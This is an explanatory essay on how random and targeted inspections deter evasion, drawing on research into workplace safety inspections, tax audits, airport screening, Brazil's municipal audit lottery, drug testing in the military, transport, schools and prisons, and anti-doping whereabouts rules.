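Random inspections have worked better in American workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (plausibly anywhere from 2% to 18%), and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

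The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also allocated some of its inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each of these inspections prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well.

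An agency can inspect the workplaces where it expects the most injuries or those where an inspection would prevent the most, and these two rules can pick different workplaces. Suppose it expects 40 injuries at a warehouse, where an inspection would prevent 5% of them, and 20 at a sawmill, where an inspection would prevent 20%. Inspecting the warehouse would prevent two injuries, while inspecting the sawmill would prevent four. In practice, choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries gets most of the benefit, and an agency can predict injuries without first running an experiment to learn which workplaces respond to inspections.

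OSHA already targets workplaces with many past injuries, but Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that these may not be the most dangerous workplaces today. They also acknowledge that "black box" predictions raise concerns about transparency and fairness.

Their estimates count only injuries at the workplaces OSHA inspects, so they leave out any deterrence elsewhere. They also rely on how employers behaved under the old selection rule, and some employers may stop reporting injuries if they learn that reporting them makes an inspection more likely.

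The researchers could estimate the benefits of targeting only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random. Without random selection, comparisons between inspected workplaces and others can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

### Staying below a threshold

The simplest selection rule is a size threshold. In 1995 Spain set up a special unit to monitor firms with more than about €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they are better qualified on average. Firms above and below the threshold face the same tax rates and reporting rules.

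In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) found that an unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below €6 million between 1995 and 2007. Firms close enough to €6 million to be tempted to report less reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000, or 1.6%, on average. That average includes firms that didn't respond. The firms that responded cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

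Firms' accounts suggest that many stayed below the line by misreporting rather than by selling less. Firms just below the line reported spending a larger share of their revenue on materials and a smaller share on wages than firms just above it. Exaggerating the cost of materials reduces taxes on profits and value added, and paying some wages off the books avoids payroll tax. If firms had only been producing less, both shares should have been lower just below the line.

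Spain still had good reason to concentrate on large firms. The unit monitored only 2% of the companies that filed a tax return, but these reported about 80% of all taxable profits. The problem is the sharp revenue threshold. If the audit probability jumped from 5% to 20% at €6 million, a firm with €6.1 million in revenue could cut its risk by 15 percentage points by reporting €5.9 million. If the probability instead rose by one percentage point for every €200,000 of revenue, the same lie would reduce it by only one point.

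Another remedy is to inspect a random sample of the people the rule would not select. OSHA does this in its main programme of planned inspections outside construction. HIOSH's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), in which Hawaii's safety agency adopts the federal rules, describes four lists of workplaces. Two contain workplaces with high or rising injury rates. Of the other two, one is a random sample of workplaces with low reported rates, used to check whether the reports are accurate, and the other is a random sample of workplaces that did not submit a required report. Without these samples, an employer could avoid the programme by reporting few injuries or not filing a report.

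### Testing an airport's profile

People can learn about a secret selection rule by seeing whom it selects. In 1999 the US aviation authority introduced CAPS, a computer system that used profiles to choose airline passengers for closer screening. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that CAPS was less secure than random searches because terrorists could test it.

A group can send its members on ordinary flights without weapons, see whom the screening system flags, and then choose someone it didn't flag to carry out the attack. If the system flags each member with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, a group of five has a 92% chance of including at least one person who isn't flagged.

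Suppose an airport can search 10% of its passengers. If it chooses them all at random, an attacker has a 10% chance of being searched. If it uses four fifths of its searches on people who fit a profile and the rest at random, an attacker who has tested the system and knows they don't fit the profile faces only about a 2% chance. Profiling makes the airport less safe against this attacker, although it may still help catch less careful ones.

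Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that testing the system can also discourage an attack. In their example, basic screening catches 20% of attackers and closer screening 85%. A lone terrorist has a 60% chance of getting the closer screening and will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Without a test flight, that chance is

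0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%,

so the terrorist attacks. With a test flight, there is a 60% chance that they learn they are on the high-risk list and give up. There is a 40% chance that they learn they are not and go ahead, with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

With these numbers, though, adding a second member reverses the result. If the system rates the two independently, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one, so testing raises the chance of a successful attack to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the ratings are independent, because intelligence services may know that the members are connected. The value of profiling therefore depends partly on how easily a group can find members with no visible links to it.

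They also find that better basic screening may help more than better profiling. In the same example, the airport stops 59% of attackers who make no test flight. If the profile flagged 70% of them instead of 60%, the airport would stop 65.5%. If new equipment instead made both levels of screening 10 percentage points better at finding weapons, the airport would stop 69%. The new equipment would also work against people who had learned that the profile missed them.

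### How much extra attention should a suspect get?

Even if nobody adapts, inspectors can spend too much time on their main suspects. William Press showed this in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009). In his model, one person in a group is an offender, and person i is the offender with probability pᵢ. Screeners repeatedly pick someone to search, choosing person i with probability qᵢ each time, and keep no record of whom they have searched. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/qᵢ searches on average, so the overall average is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over the group.

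The best rule makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. If inspectors instead search people in proportion to suspicion, so that qᵢ = pᵢ, every term in the sum is 1 and the average number of searches equals the number of people in the group. Searching everyone equally often gives the same average.

Suppose there are 20 travellers. One has an 81% chance of being the smuggler, and each of the other 19 has a 1% chance.

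| How screeners choose | Share of searches spent on the main suspect | Average searches needed to find the smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 5% | 20 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 81% | 20 |
| In proportion to the square root of suspicion | 32% | 7.8 |

Strict proportionality does badly because screeners keep searching the main suspect even when that person is innocent. The square-root rule gives the suspect nine times as much attention as anyone else, rather than 81 times as much.

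The result depends on screeners not remembering whom they have cleared. If they kept a list and searched people from most to least suspicious, they would need only 2.9 searches on average. Press's rule is therefore more relevant to a busy airport than to a tax office, which knows whom it has audited. The model also leaves out strategic evaders, who could lower their own suspicion scores.

### Lotteries and favouritism

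Officials who choose whom to inspect can spare their friends or go after their opponents. Brazil's federal government avoids this by randomly selecting which local governments to audit. These governments receive federal money for services such as schools and health care. According to Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, the comptroller's office (CGU) has drawn municipalities in public since 2003, alongside the national lottery, from those with up to 500,000 inhabitants. By February 2015 the office had carried out 2,241 audits.

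After the lottery picks a town, the CGU also randomly selects which federally funded projects to examine there, then sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. If they find clear evidence of corruption in another project, they have to report it to the head office, which decides whether to order an inspection. The CGU publishes the results online. A mayor with allies in the capital therefore can't easily keep a town off the list or steer auditors away from a particular school.

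The lottery selected many municipalities more than once, so the researchers could compare those on their first audit with those audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. Having one more audited neighbour also reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about the neighbour's audit. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the effect of past audits to mayors' fear of legal consequences. They also cite an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

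Random checks probably deterred more in Brazil than in Gujarat because more of those inspected had something to fear. Brazilian auditors found that 30% of the money they examined had been misused, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues didn't compare Brazil's audit lottery with audits that officials chose, so their study doesn't show how much favouritism the lottery prevented.

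An agency can get some of this protection without giving up targeting. At OSHA, software randomly picks batches of 5 to 50 workplaces from the inspection lists. Once a local office starts a batch, it has to finish it, though it can postpone or remove a workplace in some circumstances if it documents why.

### Learning about new kinds of evasion

An authority that targets likely violators uses past inspections to predict who they are, and those predictions become outdated if it audits only suspects. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between *exploitation* (using what you already know) and *exploration* (trying something else to learn).

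Suppose a tax office can do 100 audits a year. It knows that auditing a restaurant recovers $1,000 on average, and it believes that auditing an online seller recovers $200. If it audits only restaurants, it collects $100,000 a year. But suppose online sellers have found a new way to evade tax, and auditing one would now recover $3,000. The office could collect $300,000 by auditing only online sellers, but it can't learn this from its own records while it audits only restaurants.

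If there is a new trick and the office uses 10 of its audits on randomly chosen online sellers, it collects $120,000 in the first year and learns about the trick. If there is no trick, it collects $92,000, so the experiment costs $8,000. Even if the chance of a new trick is only 5%, the experiment pays for itself on average by the end of the second year, assuming that ten audits are enough to spot the trick and that sellers don't immediately change their behaviour.

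The IRS does both, using separate audits. Its random research audits covered about 15,000 returns a year, although Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the number had been falling. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The results help the IRS estimate unpaid tax and fit a scoring formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF), which estimates how likely an audit is to change a return significantly. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an ordinary audit, which usually covers only specific issues.

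The IRS doesn't use the results of ordinary audits to fit the DIF formula. This prevents a feedback loop in which the IRS uses the formula to pick one kind of taxpayer to audit and then fits the formula only to what those audits find. But it also means that the IRS ignores most of its audit results when updating the formula, and that research audits fall on many people who have done nothing wrong.

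Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS researchers, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the taxpayers in random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population, used different algorithms to select taxpayers from it for simulated audits, and compared the results.

Algorithms that chose the returns with the highest predicted payoff recovered a lot of tax, but their estimates of average evasion were substantially wrong. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced this error but did not guarantee accurate estimates. The researchers therefore designed a method that groups returns by predicted risk and audits more returns from the riskier groups, while giving every return some chance of selection. This method recovered about as much tax as the others.

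This method can estimate evasion correctly because it takes account of how likely each return was to be chosen. Suppose there are 100 high-risk returns and 900 low-risk ones. The office audits half of the high-risk returns and finds $2,000 of unpaid tax on each. It audits 5% of the low-risk returns and finds $100 on each. The average across its 95 audits is $1,100, which greatly exaggerates evasion in the population. But each high-risk audit stands for two returns and each low-risk audit stands for 20, so the correct average is

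(50 × 2 × $2,000 + 45 × 20 × $100) / 1,000 = $290.

If the office had never audited low-risk returns, no weighting could have told it what was on them.

However, the estimate can vary a lot by chance. If one of the low-risk audits found $10,000 instead of $100, that amount would count 20 times and raise the estimate from $290 to $488. An authority can reduce this variation by auditing more low-risk returns, but it will recover less tax.

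The test used old returns, so taxpayers couldn't react to the new selection methods. It also couldn't reveal evasion that examiners had missed in the original audits, such as hidden offshore accounts.

### Who the IRS audits

What an authority tries to maximise affects whom it audits. The IRS doesn't collect data on race, but Elzayn and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In the researchers' simulations, auditing the claimants who had underpaid the most tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. The disparity came largely from a focus on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, the algorithms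 that recovered the most tax also tended to choose people with higher incomes.

The IRS closed about 505,000 audits in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Data Book* for that year. By the end of the year, it had examined 0.4% of individual returns for tax years 2014 to 2022. It selects some returns at random for research and others based on DIF scores, mismatches with third-party reports, or links to other taxpayers under audit.

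The IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce between January and May 2025, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. With fewer auditors, each research audit is more likely to displace one that would have brought in money, so the IRS has more reason to cut its random sample. But a smaller sample would also make it slower to notice new kinds of evasion, at a time when auditing the wrong people would waste a larger share of its remaining capacity.

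## Does random drug testing reduce drug use, or change which drugs are used?

Many drug users show no signs of their drug use at work, so an employer has much less to go on in deciding whom to test than a tax office, which can use last year's returns to decide whom to audit. Armies, employers, schools and prisons therefore often choose people to test at random. But anyone can look up which drugs a standard test covers and roughly how long each one stays detectable, so users may be able to avoid getting caught by switching drugs instead of stopping.

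### How a random test works

The US Department of Transportation's *What Employers Need to Know About DOT Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2025) tells employers of transport workers, such as pilots, truck drivers and train crews, to draw names for testing with a random-number table or generator, preferably more often than the minimum of once a quarter. Everyone has an equal chance of being picked in every draw, including people who have just been tested, so workers can't relax after a test as nursing homes can after an inspection.

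The employer gives no advance notice. Once workers are told they have been picked, they must go straight to the collection site. The department advises employers to escort them there if possible, and not to let them go alone to their lockers or cars, so that they can't prepare to cheat.

The laboratory screens the sample for a fixed list of drugs, called the *panel*, and runs a second, more specific test on anything that screens positive. A result counts as positive only if the concentration reaches a set cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more users but makes it harder to rule out old or accidental exposure.

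The *detection window* is the period after use in which a test can find a drug. In urine, it is typically a few days for cocaine and heroin. Marijuana can be detectable for a few days after a single use but for several weeks in a heavy user. Alcohol disappears within hours, so employers test breath or saliva for it around the time people are working. The windows also depend on the dose, the person and the test's cutoff.

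Transport workers are all subject to random testing, but those who fail or refuse a test are then monitored far more closely. They must stop safety-sensitive work immediately, and can return only after completing a programme set by a specialist and passing another test. They then face at least six unannounced follow-up tests in the first year, and the specialist can extend these for up to five years. The employer must keep the schedule secret from them.

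Suppose a trucking firm randomly selects an eighth of its drivers for testing each quarter, so each driver has a 41% chance of being tested at least once in a year. A driver who uses marijuana heavily would fail any test. A driver who takes cocaine on one random day a month, and tests positive for three days afterwards, would fail only about one test in ten and so has about a 5% chance of being caught in a year. By the deterrence condition, testing deters this driver only if the penalty is more than 19 times as large as the gain from a year of occasional use, which might be true of losing a career.

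### The US military

The American armed forces introduced frequent random testing in 1981, with a "zero tolerance" policy towards people who failed. The table shows the share of service members who said in surveys that they had used illegal drugs in the previous month.

| Survey year | Used drugs in the past month |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 27% |
| 1982 | 19% |
| 1985 | 9% |
| 1998 | 2.6% |
| 2008 | 2%, or 12% including misuse of prescription drugs |

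The first three figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Military Drug Use Drops*, and the fourth comes from a Pentagon article, *DoD Winning 30-Year War Against Drugs in the Ranks* (Gilmore, 2000). Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects drug research, quotes the Pentagon's report on the 2008 survey. The survey's questions about prescription drugs changed in 2005, so the 12% isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

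Testing can't account for all of the roughly 90% fall in drug use in the forces between 1980 and 1998. Drug use among American civilians peaked in 1979 and started to decline after 1981. The forces may also have recruited different people. Someone who could lose their career over drug use also has a reason to lie about it, even in a confidential survey.

Mehay and Pacula (1999), in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Drug Prevention Policies*, compared service members with civilians to separate the effect of the military's drug policy from the wider trend in drug use. Suppose drug use falls by 18 percentage points in the military and by 5 points among similar civilians over the same period. If the military would otherwise have followed the civilian trend, its policy accounts for the other 13 points. Mehay and Pacula found that drug use was significantly lower in the military than among civilians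 after the policy began, but not before. They got similar results from a separate survey that followed young people over time.

This is good evidence that the policy reduced drug use, but some of the reduction could come from changes in who joined. If people who like drugs stop enlisting, drug use in the army falls even if nobody quits. *The Role of Selection Bias in Estimates of the Deterrence Effect*, a 1999 master's thesis, examined this problem. Recruiters could also have started choosing recruits from groups with less drug use. *Substance use trends among active duty military personnel* (2007) adjusted for such changes in the makeup of the force, using nine surveys of more than 150,000 people, and still found a large decline. That adjustment covers traits such as age and education, but not a person's taste for drugs.

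The comparison can also understate the effect of the military's policy, because some civilians face drug tests at work too.

Borack (1998), in *Estimate of the Impact of Drug Testing on Deterrence of Drug Use*, tried to estimate how much drug use the Navy's testing programme prevented. This is hard to measure because positive tests identify only users whom the programme failed to deter, and a sailor who gave up drugs because of testing looks the same as one who never wanted them. Any such estimate therefore needs an assumption about how many sailors would use drugs without testing, and civilian surveys are an imperfect guide to that.

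Mehay and Pacula also cite an earlier estimate by Borack that detecting a user could take one to ten years. Even such slow detection may deter sailors who consider the risk over their whole enlistment, not just next weekend. Suppose the Navy tests 20% of sailors each month, and one sailor would test positive on three days out of 30. The sailor's chance of getting caught is 2% a month, and detection takes a little over four years on average. Over a four-year enlistment, the chance of getting caught is 62%.

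### Truck drivers and other transport workers

The US government sets minimum testing rates for each kind of transport. The table shows the 2026 rates, according to the Department of Transportation's *Random Testing Rates* and its *2026 DOT Random Testing Rates Notice*. At a 50% rate, an employer with 100 covered workers must carry out at least 50 random tests a year.

| Workers | Drug tests | Alcohol tests |
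|---|---|---|
| Truck and bus drivers with commercial licences | 50% | 10% |
| Public transport | 50% | 10% |
| Pipelines | 50% | None |
| Aviation | 25% | 10% |
| Railways, except mechanical workers | 25% | 10% |
| Railway mechanical workers | 50% | 10% |

The random drug testing rate for truck drivers doubled from 25% to 50% in 2020, according to CDLLife's *USDOT announces random drug and alcohol test rates for truckers in 2026* (2026). The rules require an increase when at least 1% of random drug tests come back positive, and let the government reduce the rate again after two years below 1%. This resembles the game in which inspectors cut back once people comply, except that the law doesn't allow a testing rate below 25%.

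Crashes are a better measure of whether testing works than the share of positive tests, which counts only users who get caught. In *Drug Testing in the Trucking Industry*, Jacobson (2003) used the introduction of state and federal testing laws from the late 1980s to estimate that they reduced deaths in truck accidents by about 9 to 10%. The laws also brought in other kinds of testing, such as tests of job applicants, so random tests may account for only part of the drop.

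In *Effectiveness of Mandatory Alcohol Testing Programs in Reducing Alcohol Involvement in Fatal Motor Carrier Crashes*, Brady and colleagues (2009) compared truck and bus drivers in fatal crashes with the other drivers in the same crashes. Both groups faced the same police and the same changing attitudes to drink-driving, but the other drivers weren't tested at work. Mandatory testing was associated with a 23% lower risk that a truck or bus driver in a fatal crash had been drinking. Drink-driving campaigns could still have affected professional drivers differently, for example because they have more to lose from a conviction.

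Neither study can distinguish drivers who stopped drinking or taking drugs from those who left for jobs without tests. Other road users are safer either way. But if a firm's drug users all move to a building site that doesn't test workers, the firm's tests haven't reduced drug use and may have made the building site more dangerous.

### Schools

Some American high schools randomly test students for drugs as a condition of playing sports or joining other activities. The best evidence comes from a federal trial in 36 high schools, in seven districts that had volunteered to start testing, reported in *The Effectiveness of Mandatory-Random Student Drug Testing* (James-Burdumy, Goesling and colleagues, 2010). Researchers randomly assigned some schools to begin in the 2007–08 school year and others to wait a year, then surveyed more than 4,700 students.

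Among students in the activities covered, 16% in schools with testing said they had used a substance on their district's panel in the previous month, compared with 22% in schools without testing. Differences in other measures, including use over a longer period and use of substances outside the panel, were not statistically significant.

Testing also had no detectable effect on whether students planned to use substances. About a third of both groups said they definitely or probably would in the coming year. Testing didn't affect drug use among students in the same schools who weren't subject to it either, although some supporters had hoped that if athletes gave up drugs, their friends would too.

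One explanation is that students in the programme waited to use drugs until they could no longer be tested. Another is that some of them used as much as before but stopped admitting it. The survey was confidential, but a student who could be tested next week may not have trusted that. The districts had all chosen to adopt testing and were mostly in the South, so results could differ elsewhere.

The earlier SATURN trial, in Oregon, found less evidence of an effect. It covered 1,400 athletes in 11 high schools, five of which tested for drugs and alcohol and six of which only surveyed their athletes, according to Breaden (2007), in *Athlete Drug Testing*. Over two years, the researchers ran four follow-up surveys, each comparing the two groups on two kinds of substance use in the past month and in the past year. Testing had a significant effect in four of the 16 comparisons, all for use in the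 past year.

This is the opposite of the pattern deterrence should produce. In a passage that Drug Policy Facts quotes, the researchers point out that testing should mainly have affected recent use, because athletes faced tests during the school year but not in the summer. If the sixteen comparisons had been independent and testing had no true effect, four or more would have been significant less than 1% of the time. Chance is harder to rule out here because the comparisons involved many of the same athletes, and any athlete who reported less drug use also lowered the combined figure for drugs and alcohol. The trial also found that some risk factors for future substance use rose with testing.

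Together, the trials suggest that school testing may temporarily reduce drug use among the students subject to it. The federal trial deserves more weight because it was larger and assigned more schools, but it followed students for only a year. Neither trial gives much reason to expect a lasting change in the tested students' behaviour or any benefit for their classmates.

### Why tests steer people towards other drugs

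Drug testing can encourage users to switch to drugs outside the panel, which carry no risk of detection, or to drugs on the panel with short detection windows, which carry less risk than those with long ones. The drug with the shorter window may be the more dangerous one. Heroin, for example, often stays detectable for a much shorter time than marijuana.

Suppose a prison tests inmates at random, and marijuana stays detectable for seven days but heroin for only two. An inmate who uses marijuana once a week will fail a test on any day, while one who uses heroin once a week will fail on two days out of seven. Switching from marijuana to heroin therefore cuts the risk of a positive result by 71%.

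Such a switch would also make the programme look successful if the prison judged it by the share of tests that were positive. If 100 inmates used marijuana weekly and all of them switched to weekly heroin, the number who would fail a test on a given day would drop from 100 to about 29.

#### Cannabis and heroin in English prisons

Researchers argued about this question after prisons in England and Wales introduced mandatory random testing in the mid-1990s. Gore, Bird and Ross warned in the *BMJ* in 1996 that testing could lead prisoners to switch from cannabis to heroin, which carries a risk of HIV and hepatitis when prisoners share needles. The share of random tests positive for opiates or benzodiazepines had risen from 4.1% to 7.4% between the first two phases of the programme.

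This rise fits the warning, but it is weak evidence on its own. Heroin was becoming more common outside prison at the time, and prisoners who arrive with a habit may continue it regardless of testing. Edgar and O'Donnell (1998), in *Mandatory Drug Testing in Prisons*, asked prisoners in five prisons about the effect of testing on their drug use. Some said they had stopped or cut down because of it, and many said it had made no difference. Only a few said they had switched from cannabis to heroin.

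In later years, positive tests for cannabis fell much further than positive tests for opiates. Testing may therefore have deterred cannabis use without affecting heroin use much, which would change the mix of drugs used in prison even if nobody switched. This seems more likely than switching, because people dependent on heroin find it hard to stop and heroin's short detection window gives them less reason to try. But a few prisoners who start using heroin can do a lot of harm to themselves and others, so the warning about switching shouldn't be dismissed just because switching is rare.

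#### Synthetic cannabinoids

The evidence of substitution is stronger for synthetic cannabinoids, which prisoners often call "Spice". These drugs act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, often with stronger and less predictable effects, but ordinary cannabis tests don't detect them. When a laboratory develops a test for one of them, manufacturers can change the molecule slightly, so tests tend to miss the newest versions.

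*Adding Spice to the Porridge* (Ralphs et al., 2017) found that avoiding a positive test was a major reason for using synthetic cannabinoids in an English prison. English prisons began to test for these newer drugs in 2016. In the year to March 2018, about 11% of random tests were positive for traditional drugs and about 20% were positive when the newer drugs were included, so testing only for traditional drugs would have missed nearly half of the positives.

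Price, supply and curiosity also drew prisoners to Spice, which is easy to smuggle, for example on paper soaked in the drug. So the figures show how much drug use a test panel that covers few drugs can miss, but not how much of that use testing caused.

American soldiers and sailors also took up synthetic cannabinoids around 2010, when shops sold them openly and the military's routine tests didn't cover them. The military began routinely testing for some of them at the end of 2013. Many civilians who faced no tests used them too, so it is again hard to say how many service members would otherwise have smoked marijuana or nothing.

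Testing may also lead some people to switch to prescription drugs. Bray, Pemberton and colleagues (2010), in *Substance Use and Mental Health Trends Among U.S. Military Active Duty Personnel*, report that illegal drug use in the military fell over the long term, while prescription drug misuse and heavy drinking rose. Testing could have contributed to the rise, because someone with a prescription can explain a positive result and off-duty drinking rarely leads to one. But it is at least as plausible that the rise happened because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan left many people injured or traumatised, and because doctors everywhere were prescribing more opioids.

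#### Other drugs in American schools

In *Middle and High School Drug Testing and Student Illicit Drug Use*, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2013) used national surveys from 1998 to 2011 to look for substitution. Students at schools with drug testing used somewhat less marijuana than students at other schools, but more of other illegal drugs.

Students who want to avoid a positive result have a reason to switch from marijuana to other drugs, since most of them leave the body faster. But the schools chose whether to test. A school with a cocaine problem might start testing because of it, and the data would then link testing with more cocaine use. The researchers could adjust for differences such as students' backgrounds, but not for everything that led a school to test. The federal trial avoids this problem and found no significant increase in other drug use, though it covered far fewer schools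 and could have missed a small increase.

### Changing the panel

An authority can respond to substitution by adding drugs to the panel, but this can take years. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2025) explains the delay for fentanyl, a powerful opioid. When the department considered testing federal workers for fentanyl in 2015, the drug mostly turned up mixed with heroin. Adding it seemed unnecessary because the existing heroin test would catch most people who took it.

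People then increasingly took fentanyl on its own, and it became a leading cause of overdose deaths. The department added fentanyl to the panels for federal workers on July 7, 2025, ten years after first considering it. It expects 0.1% to 0.3% of these workers' urine samples to test positive. The urine panel also covers norfentanyl, which the body produces from fentanyl. In one study of pain patients, testing for both found 42% more positive samples than testing for fentanyl alone.

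A longer detection window can also penalize people who have already stopped using a drug, which gives users less reason to stop. One laboratory reported six people who still had norfentanyl in their urine at least a month after they said they had stopped taking fentanyl. They could have failed a drug test even if they were telling the truth.

The department had also planned to drop MDMA, or ecstasy, from the panel because at most 0.002% of samples contained it. More than a quarter of those were probably fake samples that agencies had sent to check the laboratories. Almost 40% of the positive samples also contained another drug on the panel, so testing for MDMA added little to what laboratories would have found anyway. But four commenters objected that people might use more MDMA once they knew nobody was testing for it. The department decided to keep testing for MDMA for now and study the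 question further.

The low rate of positive MDMA tests has two possible explanations. Few federal workers may want to take MDMA, which would make the test a waste of money, or many may want to but fear being caught, which would mean the test is working very well. To find out, the government could drop MDMA from the panel in some randomly chosen agencies and still test their samples for it anonymously to see whether use increased.

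The department's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* for 2026 left the panels unchanged. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation (2025) proposed adding fentanyl to the separate panel for transport workers, but the proposal has yet to become a requirement, according to *The Fentanyl Crisis Hits the Workplace*, a guide by the testing company DISA. To test these workers for fentanyl, employers would have to take a second sample under a separate company programme, because the rules forbid extra tests on the same sample.

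Marijuana could be dropped from the test panel. The federal guidelines authorise tests for drugs in the two most restrictive legal categories, and the government has been considering moving marijuana to a less restrictive one. In July 2026, 19 transport and safety organisations asked it to preserve testing for safety-sensitive workers if that happens, according to FleetOwner's *ATA leads coalition to address marijuana rescheduling safety concerns* (2026). By November the move had been delayed again, according to Lockridge's *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting* (2026).

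The kind of sample also affects which drug use a test detects. Since 2023 the transport rules have allowed saliva tests, which are harder to cheat than urine tests because a collector can easily watch a worker provide the sample. But many drugs are detectable for less time in saliva, so it is better at catching people who took something today and worse at catching those who took it last weekend. Employers can't use saliva tests until the government has certified two laboratories, one for the first test and another for a retest, and in November 2026 they were still waiting. Some situations already required a saliva test, so the Department of Transportation (2026) made directly observed urine collection the substitute from June 10.

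### How far does substitution offset deterrence?

Random testing seems to deter drug use most in the military, where people face frequent tests for years and can lose their careers. The transport studies are also encouraging, because they measure crashes and don't rely on people to report their own drug use. In schools, where the consequences are usually milder and students know when they will leave the programme, the effects are smaller and less consistent. The clearest signs that people switch drugs come from prisons, where many people have drug problems and can't leave for somewhere without tests.

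Even in prisons, substitution probably offsets only part of the reduction in use of the tested drugs, but it can still cancel out the benefit if the new drugs are more harmful. Suppose testing leads 20 out of 100 marijuana users to stop using drugs and another five to switch to a different one. If the new drug is as harmful as marijuana, total harm falls by 20%. If it is four times as harmful, total harm falls by only 5%, and if it is more than five times as harmful, testing does more harm than good. The most important harm for truck drivers is each drug's effect on driving, while for prisoners it may be the risk of overdose.

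No study has measured enough of these quantities to give an overall figure. Surveys and crash records can show whether a tested drug has become less common or less dangerous on the road, but they often miss a new drug that few researchers think to ask about.

Authorities could track substitution better by testing anonymous samples for drugs outside the panel. Before adding fentanyl, the Department of Health and Human Services had laboratories retest some federal workers' urine samples with the names removed. Like the mystery shoppers in the Chilean markets, this "pulse testing" shows what people do when they have no reason to fear that particular check. An authority that did it every year could notice a new drug long before overdose deaths revealed it. The samples would have to stay anonymous, because users would otherwise adapt to the new test too.

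## How well do unannounced tests catch doping athletes?

Doping is harder to deter than drug use at work because the drugs can help athletes earn their living. An athlete who dopes may also get advice from a coach or doctor who knows the tests well. Anti-doping agencies have responded with an unusually intrusive inspection system that requires leading athletes to say where a tester can find them for one hour every day.

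The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules, and international sports federations and national agencies organise most of the tests. WADA was founded in 1999, the year after the Festina cycling team scandal (Riedl, 2025, *A guide to the expected changes to the WADA Code*).

### Testing during training

A stimulant helps on the day of the race, so a test at the finish line has a good chance of finding it. Athletes take other drugs during training. Anabolic steroids help them build muscle, and the hormone EPO makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. The extra muscle or blood cells can last for weeks after the drug is undetectable, so an athlete can stop taking it in time to pass a test at the event and still benefit.

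Athletes know competition dates months or years ahead, so testers try to surprise them during training. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, reports that 4,073 of the 5,345 samples in its 2025 programme, or 76%, were collected outside competitions.

### One hour a day

Testers have to know where athletes are to visit them without warning. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing*, an agency puts the athletes it considers most important and most at risk of doping in a *registered testing pool* and plans at least three out-of-competition tests a year for each of them. It can also test other athletes at any time, but they have to report less about their movements.

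Before each quarter, athletes in the pool file the address where they will sleep each night, their main training location and their competition schedule. For each day, they also choose a one-hour slot between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m. and say where they will be throughout it. They must update this information if their plans change.

A tester who arrives during that hour and can't find the athlete waits until it ends. With five minutes left, the tester should phone the athlete as a last resort. An athlete who is close by can still give a sample, but the tester records how long they took to appear, in case they used the time to tamper with their urine or blood. Otherwise the missed test counts against the athlete, even if a tester finds them later that day.

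Filing late or giving inadequate information counts as a filing failure. An athlete with any three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months has broken the anti-doping rules and can be banned for up to two years, even without ever testing positive.

If testers came only during the chosen hour, athletes would effectively schedule their own inspections. Someone using a drug that clears in 12 hours could take it just after the hour ended and be clean by the same time the next day. WADA therefore requires agencies to try to test each athlete in the pool at least once outside the hour, unless intelligence suggests otherwise. An athlete who is absent at other times isn't charged with a missed test, but testers can use the time and place of the hour to work out where the athlete is likely to be. Agencies also have a reason to test an athlete more if the athlete often changes the hour at the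 last minute.

These rules take effect on 1 January 2027, along with a new edition of the World Anti-Doping Code, according to UK Anti-Doping's *Changes to blood sample collection waiting times from 1 April 2026*. They keep the daily hour and the limit of three failures. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes the main changes. Athletes will have to file their whereabouts two weeks earlier, by the 15th of the month before each quarter. Agencies will keep these records for 10 years, because investigators increasingly use them to detect violations, and will no longer conduct an administrative review of each individual failure.

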